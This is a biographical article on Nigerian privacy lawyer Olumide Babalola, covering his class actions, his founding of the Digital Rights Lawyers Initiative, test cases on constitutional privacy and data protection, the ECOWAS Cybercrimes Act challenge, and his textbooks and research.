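# Olumide Babalola: Nigerian privacy lawyer and digital rights litigator

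## Legal training, the law firm and the move into digital rights, to 2019

Olumide Babalola is a Nigerian lawyer who works on privacy, data protection and freedom of expression online. He is the managing partner of Olumide Babalola LP, a law firm in Lagos. He and Solomon Okedara founded the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative (DRLI), a non-profit that takes digital rights cases to court. Digital rights are human rights as they apply online, chiefly privacy, free expression and access to information.

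Nigeria's Constitution guarantees privacy, but when Babalola began suing over it in 2016, the courts had given little guidance on what the guarantee covers. He has spent much of his career filling that gap by bringing test cases (lawsuits meant to settle a point of law for many people beyond the parties) and writing textbooks on data protection. In June 2026, he launched an electronic law report for High Court privacy decisions that had previously gone unreported (Elike, 2026, *Nigeria breaks new ground with first dedicated Privacy Law Report*). That year he also represented the human rights lawyer Femi Falana in a privacy case that ended in a judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook.

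### The legal background

Section 37 of the 1999 Constitution protects the privacy of citizens, their homes, correspondence, telephone conversations and telegraphic communications. It is one sentence long, and judges have had to decide whether it covers a marketing call or a leaked database.

On 25 January 2019, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation (NDPR), which introduced detailed rules on personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Babalola classed the regulation in a journal article as subsidiary legislation, which ranks below a statute. The main law is now the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 (NDPA), which created a regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). Miango (2026) explains in *Personal Data* that people can complain to the NDPC under section 46 about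 a data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process their data. Section 51 lets them sue for compensation.

A person who alleges a breach of section 37 can also bring a fundamental rights action, which has its own 2009 rules. An ordinary civil suit commonly begins with a writ of summons and leads to a trial with witnesses, but in a fundamental rights action the judge normally decides on affidavits (sworn written statements) and the documents attached to them. According to Legalnaija, a Nigerian legal website, the Supreme Court requires two separate actions when the same facts support both a fundamental rights claim and other claims.

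### Training and early practice

Babalola attended the Lagos campus of the Nigerian Law School, which prepares law graduates for the bar. He mentioned this in January 2026 when he congratulated the school's new Director-General, Gbemi Odusote, who had taught him property law there (TheNigeriaLawyer, *Small Error, Big Legal Risks*, 2026). No reliable source states where or when he earned his first law degree, when he was called to the bar, who first employed him or when he founded his firm.

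The firm was apparently running by 2016, since it received an award in New York that year, according to a profile on Legalnaija. The profile needs some caution because Babalola or his firm probably supplied the text. Whole sentences of it also appear in a speaker biography from GRC World Forums, a conference organiser, which probably got them from the same source.

According to the same profile, he compiled a casebook on labour and employment law because he regularly had to write legal opinions on the subject for "his multi-national company". The phrase could mean an employer or a client, and neither version names the company. His other early books were a history of the office of Attorney-General of the Federation and a casebook on corporate law. The firm handled consumer rights, class actions, employment disputes, commercial litigation and digital rights. The press still described him mainly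 as a consumer lawyer. Anaba, for example, introduced him in *Dictionary on judicial words, phrases debuts* as "a Lagos-based consumer rights lawyer".

The dictionary in that headline was *Babalola's Law Dictionary*, which he was promoting by early 2018. It collects 2,130 words and phrases that the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court have defined in their judgments since 1955, and cites the case for each. Nigerian judges often borrow definitions from foreign works such as *Black's Law Dictionary*. Once an appellate court has adopted a definition, a lawyer can cite the Nigerian judgment for it, which carries more weight than the foreign book alone. In The Guardian Nigeria's *Why I published law dictionary*, Babalola said he had noticed a gap in the existing dictionaries. His profile describes the book as "reputed" to be Nigeria's first law dictionary, without saying by whom. The publicity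 that Anaba quoted claimed only that no other Nigerian book had more than 2,000 defined terms.

To go with the book, he set up an annual quiz for lawyers in their first years of practice, with a first prize of ₦250,000. All the questions came from the dictionary, and entrants had to buy a copy. Temidayo Adewoye, of the firm Perchstone & Graeys, won the first edition in June 2018. The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, covered the second, where Babalola complained that the profession had neglected its young lawyers: "All we do is just talk, no action."

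### Two class actions

Babalola came to privacy law through consumer litigation, particularly class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group whose members the court need not identify. He argued for the procedure in *The Increasing Need For Utility Of Class Actions* (2020), an essay on the legal publishing site Mondaq. He wrote that Lagos court rules had allowed such suits since 1972, but that he knew of no reported Nigerian decision in a consumer class action. He blamed public interest lawyers for not using the rules, and both lawyers and judges for confusing class actions with representative actions, in which named people sue for an identifiable group that has authorised them.

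In September 2016 Babalola filed a class action against Apple over faulty touch screens on the iPhone 6. He gives his own account of the case in *The Court Of Appeal Clears The Air* (Mondaq, 2020). Justice D. T. Okuwobi of the Lagos High Court certified the class, national newspapers published the order, and Apple received the court papers at its office in California. Apple's lawyer, Funke Agbor, then objected that Babalola had skipped a step that consumer protection law required before suing. The judge agreed and struck out the case. The judge also held that each iPhone owner had a separate contract of sale, and that Babalola had no authority to enforce other people's contracts.

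On 6 December 2019 the Court of Appeal rejected the reasoning about contracts. It held that a class representative does not need other buyers to assign their contracts to him, because the judge can appoint someone to represent people who cannot be identified or found. But the court upheld the objection about the missing step, so Babalola lost the case. The legal gain was also smaller than his account suggests, because in distinguishing the two procedures, the court limited class actions to the interpretation of written instruments and statutes, the administration of estates, and trust, customary, family or communal property. A claim over a defective phone qualifies only if a court treats the warranty as a written instrument.

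The five distinctions the court drew match a table in Babalola's essay almost word for word, so the judges may well have taken them from his argument. Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025), a practice guide for litigators, has since cited *Babalola v Apple Inc* for the meaning of a class action in Nigeria.

The case that turned him towards privacy began the same year, when he sued the four big mobile operators, MTN, Etisalat, Airtel and Glo, in the Lagos High Court over marketing calls and text messages that annoyed people across the country. In *Career Pathways In Privacy And Data Protection For Young Legal Professionals*, a talk to young lawyers, Babalola (2020) said it was, "to my mind", the first privacy class action in Nigeria. Justice S. A. Onigbanjo certified the class. Enough is Enough, a civic group that sponsored a radio programme about the case, then ran a campaign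 that, by Babalola's count, persuaded more than 1,000 people to join.

He had framed the case as a fundamental rights action under section 37. On 17 January 2018 the High Court held that the complaint did not suit that procedure and that it could not decide the dispute without hearing witnesses. Babalola won the appeal on 29 September 2021. By his later account, the Court of Appeal held that the case was a proper fundamental rights action because the claimants had principally asked for two declarations that the calls and messages infringed their privacy.

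The Court of Appeal rejected Babalola's argument that a court could never hear oral evidence in such cases. It held that a judge who finds the affidavits in conflict should first try to resolve the conflict from the attached documents, and may call witnesses if that fails. The court declined to decide the claim itself because the record of the trial proceedings was inadequate, and sent the parties back to start again. After five years, the litigation had established that subscribers could use the procedure, but had not settled whether the operators had broken the law.

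Babalola also credits the lawsuit and the campaign around it with compelling the telecoms regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission, to introduce its "Do Not Disturb" code, which lets subscribers block marketing messages. But lawsuits by individual subscribers added to the pressure. Techpoint Africa, a technology news site, described one by Emmanuel Anene, which led a Federal High Court in Abuja to order Airtel to pay ₦5 million. By the regulator's figures, about four million subscribers activated the code between February and April 2017. Babalola said it cut unwanted messages "to the barest minimum", but Techpoint Africa found that some of these subscribers still received them.

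He recalled that when people in the industry suggested he withdraw the suit, he answered that it was "not for today's troubles but for the future struggles". After the 2018 defeat he resolved to get an appeal ruling on telemarketing and privacy, and he read up on foreign law, including the American idea of a right to be left alone. He already had one helpful Nigerian precedent, *Nwali v EBSIEC* (2014), in which the Court of Appeal held that "privacy of citizens" in section 37 is general and covers every aspect of a person's life. He complained that lower courts seldom followed it. They read section 37 as protecting homes and treated other intrusions as torts, civil wrongs that a claimant must pursue through an ordinary suit.

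By early 2020 Babalola had filed more than twenty privacy and data protection cases. In one, the Lagos High Court accepted that noise from a neighbour's compound can invade privacy. In another, he represented the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative in a challenge to a telecoms regulation that let police obtain the times, numbers and locations of a person's calls without a warrant. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation, had documented three cases since 2017 in which police used such data to lure and arrest journalists. The claimants submitted that reporting to the court, according to CPJ (2020).

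### The founding of DRLI

In 2018 Babalola was one of seven West African digital rights lawyers selected to attend the Internet Governance Forum in Paris, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. There he and Okedara, who had each been bringing digital rights cases alone, discussed an organisation that could do so on a larger scale. They registered DRLI in Nigeria in January 2019 and it began work at once, as Okedara recalled in Media Defence's *Interview with Solomon Okedara from Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative (DRLI)*.

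The founders said they were worried about "digital authoritarianism", by which they meant surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and the prosecution of people for what they post. They set out to oppose it using the law, through litigation first and then through advocacy, research and training. DRLI's remit covers online expression, data protection, digital identity, internet access, and the ownership of online works and digital assets.

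Neither man gave up his own practice. A governing council made up of lawyers and a legal academic oversees the organisation, and its staff run it. Okedara seems to have done more of the daily management. He signed the Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative's 2020 brochure, *Our World In a Glance*, as Director of Projects, and a news report from the same year calls him Director of Operations. Babalola appears in both only as co-founder.

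Two people could not cover a country of 36 states, so DRLI built networks of volunteer lawyers, one for online expression and one for data protection. It trained them in "litigation surgeries", where participants analyse real cases. Its entry in the directory of the Grassroots Justice Network, which it joined in 2024, lists the membership as more than 350 lawyers. DRLI supplied that figure itself, as it did its case counts of over 30 in the 2020 brochure and over 50 by the time of Okedara's interview in 2021.

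The brochure lists three outside funders: Media Defence, which pays for the legal defence of journalists around the world; Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic investment firm; and Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation that began in Nigeria. It does not give the amounts.

Media Defence funded the Digital Rights Advancement Project, which defends journalists, bloggers and citizen journalists in court for free. DRLI announced the project in September 2020, and Babalola promised to contact newsrooms and journalists' associations across the country, according to Freelanews' *‘Commendable’ Lawyers group launches free bloggers defence (Photo)* (2020). The project's lawyers took on cases involving arrests, detentions, prosecutions, alleged torture and penalties against broadcasters. About 30 of the cases Okedara counted in 2021 concerned media freedom and online expression.

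Data protection needed a different approach, because people often do not know that a company has mishandled their information. The NDPR was issued in the same month that DRLI was registered, and Babalola recalled being "elated" by it. The regulation required data controllers to publish a privacy policy and, as he read it, allowed civil society groups to sue over breaches. He could therefore check a company's website and, if the policy was missing or defective, bring a case without first finding an injured customer. He also argued that claimants could enforce the NDPR through section 37, and so through the fundamental rights procedure, though judges had yet to be convinced.

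The regulation also brought commercial work. In 2019 NITDA licensed Olumide Babalola LP as a data protection compliance organisation, a private firm that helps businesses meet the NDPR's requirements. Babalola was also suing other companies at the time for neglecting those requirements.

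## Test cases on privacy and online speech, 2019 to 2023

In January 2021 Babalola wrote that privacy claimants in Nigerian courts first faced the question of whether they could enforce data protection rules as part of the constitutional right to privacy in section 37 or had to bring an ordinary civil suit. Much of his litigation after 2019 tried to persuade judges that section 37 covers data protection.

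A fundamental rights action usually needs no witnesses, so it should finish sooner than an ordinary suit. Under the 2009 rules, judges must also welcome public interest suits and may not strike out a human rights case because the claimant lacks standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. A group such as DRLI can therefore sue on behalf of people it does not know.

The remedies differ too. A successful claimant in a fundamental rights action can get a declaration, an injunction or damages, while the penalties under the NDPR are fines. For a data controller dealing with more than 10,000 people, the fine is 2% of annual gross revenue or ₦10 million, whichever is greater, according to Templars (2021), one of Nigeria's largest commercial law firms.

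A claimant who picks the wrong procedure can lose before the court examines what happened to the data. In *Tukur v Government of Taraba State* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the breach of a fundamental right must be the main claim in a fundamental rights action, not secondary to another complaint. Such an action therefore fails if the judge decides that it is mainly about the NDPR.

In his 2021 article, Babalola set out both sides without taking a position because his own cases were on appeal. He later disclosed that he had prepared the appellants' brief in one of them, arguing that data protection is a component of privacy. He relied on the broad reading of section 37 in *Nwali v EBSIEC* and on the NDPR's preamble, which refers to concerns about privacy. On this view, section 37 already protects personal data, and the regulation provides the details.

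Adekemi Omotubora, a law lecturer at the University of Lagos, was the most persistent critic of that position. She pointed out that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists data protection separately from privacy. Nigeria's Constitution has no such separate right, and she doubted that a regulation could create one. The law firm Templars also noted that the NDPR treats any breach of it as a breach of the Act that set up NITDA, the agency that issued the regulation. The firm concluded that claimants should use the remedies in that Act or bring an ordinary suit. It also argued that a court hearing a fundamental rights action, which is purely civil, could hardly impose the fines and prison terms that the Act and the regulation prescribe. That is true, but it does not rule out an action by a claimant who wants only a declaration or an injunction.

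### A split among the judges

In 2020, judges gave four rulings on whether section 37 extends to data protection, and Babalola took part in all the cases. Two judges of the Ogun State High Court accepted that it does. Justice Ibrahim Watila of the Federal High Court rejected the idea twice, once in a suit by DRLI against Unity Bank.

Only one of the four rulings let the claimant use the fundamental rights procedure. DRLI had sued L.T. Solutions & Multimedia Limited over a tweet that allegedly offered more than 200 million Nigerian and international mailing lists for sale. DRLI argued under section 37 and the NDPR that the company had no legal basis for processing the data. Justice O. Ogunfowora held that judges should read section 37 broadly, to include personal data protected by the NDPR. Templars, which opposed the decision, mentions neither the company's defence nor any order against it.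 The judgment is unreported, and its suit number is in doubt because Templars gives it the number that Babalola assigns to a different case.

Justice Watila took the opposite view on 9 December 2020. The Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative, Babalola's client in the earlier challenge to police access to call records, had sued the National Identity Management Commission (NIMC), which runs the national identity database. On behalf of Daniel John, it sought to stop NIMC from issuing digital identity cards until outside experts had reported on the security of its applications. The judge struck out the suit, holding that the main claim concerned the NDPR and that the privacy claim was incidental to it. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the claimant's first request was for a declaration that section 37 includes data protection, and the judge held that even this was not a principal fundamental rights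 claim.

Templars found the judge's reasoning persuasive and thought the ruling might survive an appeal, though it considered the issue far from settled. It advised claimants to put the constitutional breach first and the NDPR second or, preferably, to sue separately under the NDPR. Neither the Federal High Court nor the Ogun State High Court could bind the other because both were trial courts, so a claimant's chances depended on the judge.

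### The ₦15,000 correction fee

The Court of Appeal considered the question in another DRLI case against NIMC. Adeyemi Atayero had registered for a national identity number and received a slip with the wrong month of birth. NIMC asked him for ₦15,000 to correct it. In February 2020 Atayero, DRLI and a third applicant, Olasunkanmi Bello, sued in the Ogun State High Court. They relied on section 37 and on article 3.1 of the NDPR, which they read as giving a right to free correction. Among other things, they asked for an order to correct the record and a permanent ban on charging anyone else, according to TheNigeriaLawyer.

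NIMC objected that the court had no jurisdiction. On 15 July 2020 Justice A. A. Akinyemi agreed and struck out the suit, although he accepted that privacy extends to "communication and personal data". He saw no intrusion, but said the case would have been different if NIMC had obtained the data without consent or had given outsiders unauthorised access to it. The claimants had not alleged that the mistake was NIMC's fault. They were really challenging a federal agency's decision to charge for a service, and under section 251 of the Constitution only the Federal High Court can hear such a challenge.

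The Court of Appeal in Ibadan gave judgment on 24 September 2021. Chima records in *Incorporated Trustees of Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative & Ors. v NIMC (2021)* that Okedara and Babalola appeared for the appellants and that Justice Abba Bello Mohammed wrote the lead judgment. The judge held, almost exactly as Babalola had argued, that section 37 includes the protection of personal data and that the NDPR is one of the legal instruments that safeguard this right.

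The court still dismissed his clients' appeal and ordered them to pay ₦100,000 in costs. Justice Mohammed wrote that they had tried to "masquerade" a challenge to an administrative fee as a fundamental rights suit. The court held that the NDPR gave no absolute right to free correction, because it made the right subject to other public policies, and that NIMC's own statute allowed it to charge.

Babalola called it a "watershed decision" that had ended the debate, at least for the moment. That description is fair as to the general principle. CYRILLA's *Digital Rights Lawyers Initiative v National Identity Management Commission*, an entry in a database of digital rights cases, notes that this was the first appellate decision on the nature of the NDPR, but warns that it could harm people who later try to enforce their rights over their data. After this case, a claimant cannot assume that every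 breach of an NDPR right is also a breach of section 37. Claims that someone collected data without consent or exposed it to others are safer. A defendant could also argue that the passage on section 37 was obiter, and so does not bind later courts, because the appellants would have lost without it.

Lower courts have nonetheless followed it. In *Bonje v Guaranty Trust Bank*, a suit filed in 2024, the Lagos High Court treated the point as established precedent. It held that rights under the 2023 Act also fall within section 37, according to Mondaq's *A data privacy breach is now enforceable as a constitutional right*. Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that another judge cited the NIMC decision before ordering X Corp, the owner of the social network X, to identify the operator of an anonymous account. But after Falana's victory over Meta in 2026, Mondaq's *Intermediary liability,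 data protection and platform responsibility* questioned whether the framers of section 37 meant it to protect sensitive data such as medical information, and suggested that an appeal court should decide.

### Suing over other people's data

Defendants often objected that the organisations suing them had suffered no harm. Justice Watila had some sympathy with this objection in the digital identity card case, holding that only data subjects, the people the data describes, could sue under the NDPR and the NITDA Act. That rule would make a case like the mailing list one hard to bring, because few people on such a large list would know that someone was selling it.

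The NIMC appeal judgment was more favourable to public interest groups than its result suggests. The trial judge had followed two Court of Appeal decisions in holding that several applicants could not file one fundamental rights application together. Those decisions treated the right to sue as an individual one, partly because the Constitution gives it to "any person". Justice Mohammed said they rested essentially on the old procedural rules of 1979. The 2009 rules expressly allow associations and activists to sue for others, and under Nigeria's Interpretation Act a singular word in a statute includes the plural. He also cited *Olumide Babalola v Attorney-General of the Federation*, an earlier case in Babalola's own name, in support. He added that most human rights claims set weak individuals against powerful state bodies, and that a narrow reading would keep many of those individuals out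 of court.

That protection applies only in fundamental rights proceedings, so the argument about standing depends on the argument about section 37. The court said in the same judgment that a person may have standing to sue and still have the suit "disabled by the procedure he has adopted". Judges have been less welcoming outside that procedure. The Federal High Court refused to let an association of privacy lawyers join a suit over who controls the database of Bank Verification Numbers, the identifiers that Nigerian banks issue to their customers. DRLI was already a defendant. According to Finance in Africa, the judge reasoned that the Attorney-General already represented the public interest. BusinessDay reported that standing was also one of the main issues when another group, the Personal Data Protection Awareness Initiative, sued under the 2023 Act over CCTV and website tracking.

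Babalola's firm, in its own name and alongside Olasunkanmi Bello, sued the Swedish company behind Truecaller, an app that identifies unknown callers. They alleged that the app had collected Bello's phone number without his consent and shown it to strangers. The company challenged the firm's right to sue. It also argued that an Indian affiliate ran the service in Nigeria, that section 37 protects conversations and not phone numbers, and that identifying callers served public safety. Although the firm had standing, the case failed for lack of evidence.

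Justice J. K. Omotosho of the Federal High Court accepted that privacy includes personal data, but found that the applicants had not shown anyone could find their numbers through the app. He also held that the data controllers were the Truecaller users who had agreed to share their contacts. BusinessDay's *Olumide Babalola LP & Anor v. True Software Scandinavia AB and Anor* summarises the judgment, which appeared in a law report in 2024. The ruling on data controllers is open to question because the people listed in an uploaded address book have not consented, yet they would have to pursue their acquaintances instead of the company that built the directory.

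### The challenge to the Cybercrimes Act

Babalola's best-known speech case went to the ECOWAS Court, which hears human rights claims against members of the Economic Community of West African States. On 6 November 2018 the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative asked the court to condemn section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act 2015. The court's judgment, *Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Federal Republic of Nigeria* (2020), names Babalola as the applicant's counsel. TheNigeriaLawyer's report on the ruling named Chukwudi Ajaegbo instead. The two may have worked on the case together, but the judgment is the better evidence. DRLI lists the suit among its strategic cases in its brochure, although a different organisation filed it two months before DRLI was registered.

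Section 24 made it a crime to send a message by computer that was "grossly offensive", indecent or menacing. It also covered messages the sender knew were false and sent to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety". The penalty was a fine of up to ₦7 million, up to three years in prison, or both. Another subsection punished online threats and extortion with up to ten years in prison.

The applicant relied on two treaties that bind Nigeria, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under both, a law that restricts speech must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must be a necessary and proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The applicant said section 24 failed all these requirements. Nigeria answered that its parliament had properly passed the law to protect the rights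 of others, and that the court should not interfere in domestic legislation. Nigeria did not respond to the complaints about vague wording and disproportionate punishment.

In its ruling of 10 July 2020, the court admitted that "grossly offensive" was open to different interpretations and that words such as "annoyance" and "ill will" were generic. It still found the wording clear enough, because states have some discretion in defining crimes and Nigerian courts would interpret the section within the wider criminal law. It also accepted the law's aims. Section 24 failed because the court considered its criminal penalties unnecessary in a democratic society and disproportionate. The court's reasoning on this point was loose, since it spoke of five to ten years in prison for offensive speech when those terms applied to threats and extortion.

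Media Defence's *Black History Month* therefore reports the opposite of the holding when it states that the court found the wording insufficiently precise. DRLI's brochure gives a similar impression by describing the section as "vague, broad and ambiguous".

The court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend section 24. It rejected the applicant's other main claim, that police had used the section to arrest nine of its members and associates. The applicant had supplied a list of names and an opinion article from the news site SaharaReporters, but no testimony from any of the nine. The applicant had standing because the court lets a registered organisation sue in the public interest without a mandate from the victims, provided it seeks nothing for itself.

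Nigeria had still not amended section 24 when the same court ruled against it again on 25 March 2022, in a case brought by the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian advocacy group. MFWA's *ECOWAS Court orders Nigeria to align its cybercrime law* reported that ruling. Nigeria amended the section in 2024, after both judgments, so Babalola's suit deserves only part of the credit. The new text punishes people who knowingly send false messages in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or a threat to life, so an intention to annoy or insult is no longer enough.

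The amendment rewrote wording that the court had accepted in 2020 but kept criminal punishment, which the court had faulted. Offenders still faced a fine of up to ₦7 million and possible imprisonment. A narrower offence makes punishment easier to justify. SERAP nevertheless returned to the ECOWAS Court in January 2025 to challenge the new version, as Nairametrics' *SERAP asks ECOWAS Court to repeal Section 24 of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act* (2025) reported.

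### DRLI's wider record

Media Defence, one of DRLI's funders, credits it with more than 50 digital rights cases since 2019, the same total Okedara gave in 2021. Neither source gives a breakdown of the results.

In his interview with Media Defence, Okedara described a man whom police arrested after he filmed alleged police brutality and posted the video on Facebook. They held him beyond the constitutional limit of 48 hours. DRLI sued in the Federal High Court, which declared the arrest and detention illegal and awarded damages against the police. Its lawyers also got some journalists discharged from prosecution and others released on bail. Okedara was still waiting for judgment in a case for protesters whose phones police had destroyed. He complained of needless adjournments and of judges who lacked the courage to rule against the government.

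Babalola failed to force Nigeria to pass a data protection statute. In July 2021 he went back to the ECOWAS Court, arguing that a regional agreement on personal data obliged the country to enact a comprehensive law. The government replied with a list of twelve existing instruments, from the Constitution to the NDPR. On 13 March 2023 the court held that these were enough, because a country could provide the required protection without putting it in a single Act.

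In *The sweet and sour parts of the ECOWAS Court's decision*, Babalola conceded that the ruling gave Nigeria "bragging rights" but feared that it would make legislators complacent. A data protection bill was then before the House of Representatives, with nine days left in the legislative term. Nigeria enacted the NDPA that year.

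## Books, postgraduate research and legal education, 2020 to 2026

When Babalola began suing under the NDPR, he had very little case law to cite because the regulation was new and most of the few Nigerian rulings on data protection were unpublished. To help supply the missing material, he began collecting foreign judgments in 2020 and then wrote a textbook.

### The two books

The *Casebook on Data Protection* (2020) began during the COVID-19 lockdown. In the preface, quoted in a review by TheNigeriaLawyer, Babalola recalled being frustrated that he had no suitable authorities to support his arguments. He started gathering foreign decisions in late March 2020 and had reached the 57th when he thought of making a book. The book has 659 pages and, according to his speaker profile for GRC World Forums, contains 144 decisions of European courts. Its 14 chapters cover subjects including employees'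 data, transfers abroad, remedies and whether personal data is property. For each case, Babalola gives the facts, the court's own words and sometimes a short comment.

European cases were useful because NITDA had modelled the NDPR on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. If a Nigerian judge found a term in the NDPR unclear, a European court might already have interpreted it. Foreign judgments do not bind Nigerian courts, and Babalola claimed only that they offered guidance where the wording was similar.

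The NDPR often differed from the GDPR. The GDPR makes exceptions for crime prevention, journalism and household activities, among other things, while the NDPR's only express exception concerns transfers abroad. The casebook has about 21 decisions on the European exceptions. A Nigerian lawyer could use these decisions only by analogy, perhaps in an argument about section 45 of the Constitution, which allows some laws to limit fundamental rights.

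Some of the book's foreign case law is also out of date. The book includes Richard Lloyd's suit against Google, which resembles Babalola's own class actions. Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, whom he accused the company of secretly tracking. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court stopped his claim in November 2021, so anyone using the 2020 edition has to check for later rulings.

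The reviewer, whom Babalola had asked to write about the book, called it "a remarkably useful collection of cases" but found misprints in the table of contents, including "Pata Protection" and "Data Dreach".

*Privacy and Data Protection Law in Nigeria* (2021) is a 264-page textbook. Its 22 chapters begin with the meaning and history of privacy, then cover the NDPR and how to enforce it. Two Senior Advocates of Nigeria, a rank reserved for leading lawyers, reviewed it favourably. In *Interrogating Babalola’s privacy and data protection law in Nigeria*, published in The Guardian Nigeria, Dr Pinheiro admired the patient introduction for newcomers, which sorts privacy into 20 categories and considers how communal living limits it in African societies. Oladapo Olanipekun praised the plain English and careful referencing. He also highlighted Babalola's argument that NITDA had claimed wider powers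 in the NDPR than its own statute gave it, for example over manual records and activity outside Nigeria.

Olanipekun complained that the style of the headings kept changing, that the chapters on sensitive data and data security ended abruptly, and that the book had no index, table of cases or table of statutes. He thought the omissions did not reduce the book's quality, but they must make it harder for a practising lawyer to find a case quickly.

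Babalola ended the book by proposing a data protection statute, an independent regulator, a panel to settle complaints quickly, and more teaching of the subject in universities. He also asked judges to enforce data protection as either a constitutional right or an ordinary private one, a more flexible position than the one he took in court.

His profile for GRC World Forums describes the two works as Nigeria's first textbooks on data protection. The best support for this claim comes from Olanipekun, who knew of no earlier legal text on privacy and data protection apart from journal articles and seminar papers, though he did not say that he had searched for one.

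Babalola later made the 2021 book free to read, as reported in DNL Legal and Style's *Olumide Babalola's Landmark Book on Privacy and Data Protection in Nigeria*. Students using it still need another source for the 2023 Act. He has also co-edited the essay collection *Emerging Jurisprudence on Privacy and Data Protection in Nigeria* (2023) and written a second casebook with Uchenna Nnawuchi. In early 2024 he compiled a bibliography of 126 academic articles on the subject.

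### Postgraduate study

By January 2022 Babalola was studying for a master's degree in law (LLM) at the University of Reading in England. His course was International Commercial Law with ICT (information and communications technology). No reliable source confirms that he received the degree, but he probably did, since he went on to doctoral research. In 2021 he wrote a paper on connected devices (everyday objects that exchange data over the internet) and led a team that reported on data protection authorities across Africa.

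His interests then moved from the text of data protection law towards its history and politics. In December 2022 Samuel Singler, a criminology lecturer at the University of Oxford, invited him to co-author a paper on Nigeria's border controls and the influence of richer countries on its privacy obligations. Babalola recalled in *Privacy is not FDI* that they presented it at Oxford in June 2023.

By 2025 he was a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth, studying how far Nigerian beliefs about privacy depend on culture. In June 2026 Elike called him "Dr" in The Sun, as did Gbadebo (2026) in *Data Protection*, a report for Leadership. The two articles are nearly identical and probably come from the same press release, so they count as one source for the title. TheNigeriaLawyer had named him without it that January, so he may have received the doctorate between January and June. No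 reliable source gives the title of his thesis, the date of the award or the university that made it, though it was probably Portsmouth.

### The case against NITDA

While at Reading, Babalola wrote a detailed critique of the people and bodies responsible for enforcing the NDPR. In *Nigeria's data protection legal and institutional model* (Babalola, 2022), which first appeared online in 2021, he described NITDA as Nigeria's "self-assigned" data protection authority. The agency's 2007 statute allows it to issue guidelines on electronic governance and to monitor electronic data interchange, the exchange of information between businesses by computer. He argued that neither power extends to regulating data protection.

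This was an awkward argument for a lawyer suing under the NDPR, because if NITDA had no power to issue the regulation, a court could declare it invalid and his clients would lose one of their main legal tools. He wanted a statute to replace the NDPR, and hoped NITDA would run the existing system as well as it could in the meantime. He did not ask for the regulation to be declared invalid.

Because NITDA had drafted the rules for its own role, they contained no clear provisions on its duties or independence. They did require the agency to set up an Administrative Redress Panel to investigate complaints. Babalola found no mention of the panel in NITDA's 2020 performance report and concluded that, as of May 2021, it did not exist. Yet Justice Watila had held in December 2020, in DRLI's suit against Unity Bank, that people must complain to the panel before they could go to court. Babalola thought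 an appeal court would reverse the ruling because the NDPR creates the panel "without prejudice" to the right to sue, and appellate judges had already defined that phrase as "without loss of any right".

He also objected to the private compliance organisations that NITDA licensed. They audited companies on the regulator's behalf but could also work for those companies as consultants. Babalola compared this to being both prosecutor and defence counsel in the same case, and getting paid for it. His own firm held a licence, so he knew the business first-hand.

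In 2019 and 2020, 635 data controllers filed an audit, only 17 of them public bodies. Babalola found no evidence that the audits had improved compliance, partly because an audit report did not have to include a plan for fixing the problems it identified. He preferred a register of all data controllers, as in Britain, Ghana and Kenya.

Another gap concerned the transfer of data abroad. Either NITDA or the Attorney-General could decide whether a foreign country protected data well enough to receive it, but no rule explained who could apply for such a decision or how to make one.

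Babalola's criticisms of the panel and the audits are the most persuasive because they rest on what NITDA had done or failed to do. No appeal court definitively ruled on his doubts about the agency's powers. The government created a separate data protection bureau in 2022, and the NDPA replaced it with the NDPC a year later. These changes resolved his objection to NITDA as regulator, but many others had also called for a proper statute, and nothing links the changes to his article.

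### When did Nigerians gain a right to privacy?

Babalola (2025), in *The constitutional origins of the right to privacy in Nigeria*, argued that the right dates from 24 October 1959, when Nigeria was still a British colony and a list of fundamental rights became law as the Sixth Schedule to the 1954 constitutional order. Most accounts date the right almost a year later, to the Independence Constitution, which took effect on 1 October 1960.

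The idea of a bill of rights had taken years to win acceptance. When the politician Obafemi Awolowo proposed one at a constitutional conference in 1953, the British Colonial Secretary mocked it, saying Nigerians could write "God is Love" into their constitution if they wished, but not while he was in the chair. In 1958 a commission under Henry Willink, investigating the fears of Nigeria's ethnic minorities, rejected their demands for new regions and recommended guaranteed rights instead. A conference in London that autumn agreed on a text for the future Independence Constitution. Nigerian leaders then asked for the rights to take effect early, so that they would apply during the federal election of December 1959.

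Babalola took this last step mainly from a 1963 article by the legal scholar Karel Vasak, who gave the October date and reported that the 1960 Constitution repeated the schedule with a few minor amendments. He also cited two 1959 suits in the High Court of the Northern Region, *Cheranci v Cheranci* and *Olawoyin v Attorney-General*. Both relied on the schedule, so the rights in it must already have been enforceable. To counter the possible objection that a schedule is only an attachment, he cited Supreme Court decisions that treat schedules as part of the law itself.

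The evidence for the date is good, but the two lawsuits' connection to privacy is less clear. Babalola wrote that the claimants relied on privacy among other rights, but he did not explain how, and he never gave the analysis of *Olawoyin* that he promised in a footnote. He also faulted the historian Charles Parkinson for leaving the rights out of an account of the 1954 constitution, but they were not added to that constitution until five years after it came into force.

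The correction makes almost no difference to a court today. It moves the starting date by a little over eleven months but does not change the origins of the text or the meaning of section 37. It is useful to historians, and to lawyers who want to cite the 1959 cases as early interpretations of the right.

The article is more useful on the origin of the wording. The officials who drafted the bill of rights used the European Convention on Human Rights for 14 of its 18 sections, and took the right to respect for "private and family life" from article 8. Babalola concluded that European law is therefore a persuasive precedent on privacy in Nigeria, which also helps to justify his casebook. But the modern section 37 uses "private and family life" only in its heading. Its text protects the "privacy of citizens", so a defendant can still argue that European judges were interpreting different words.

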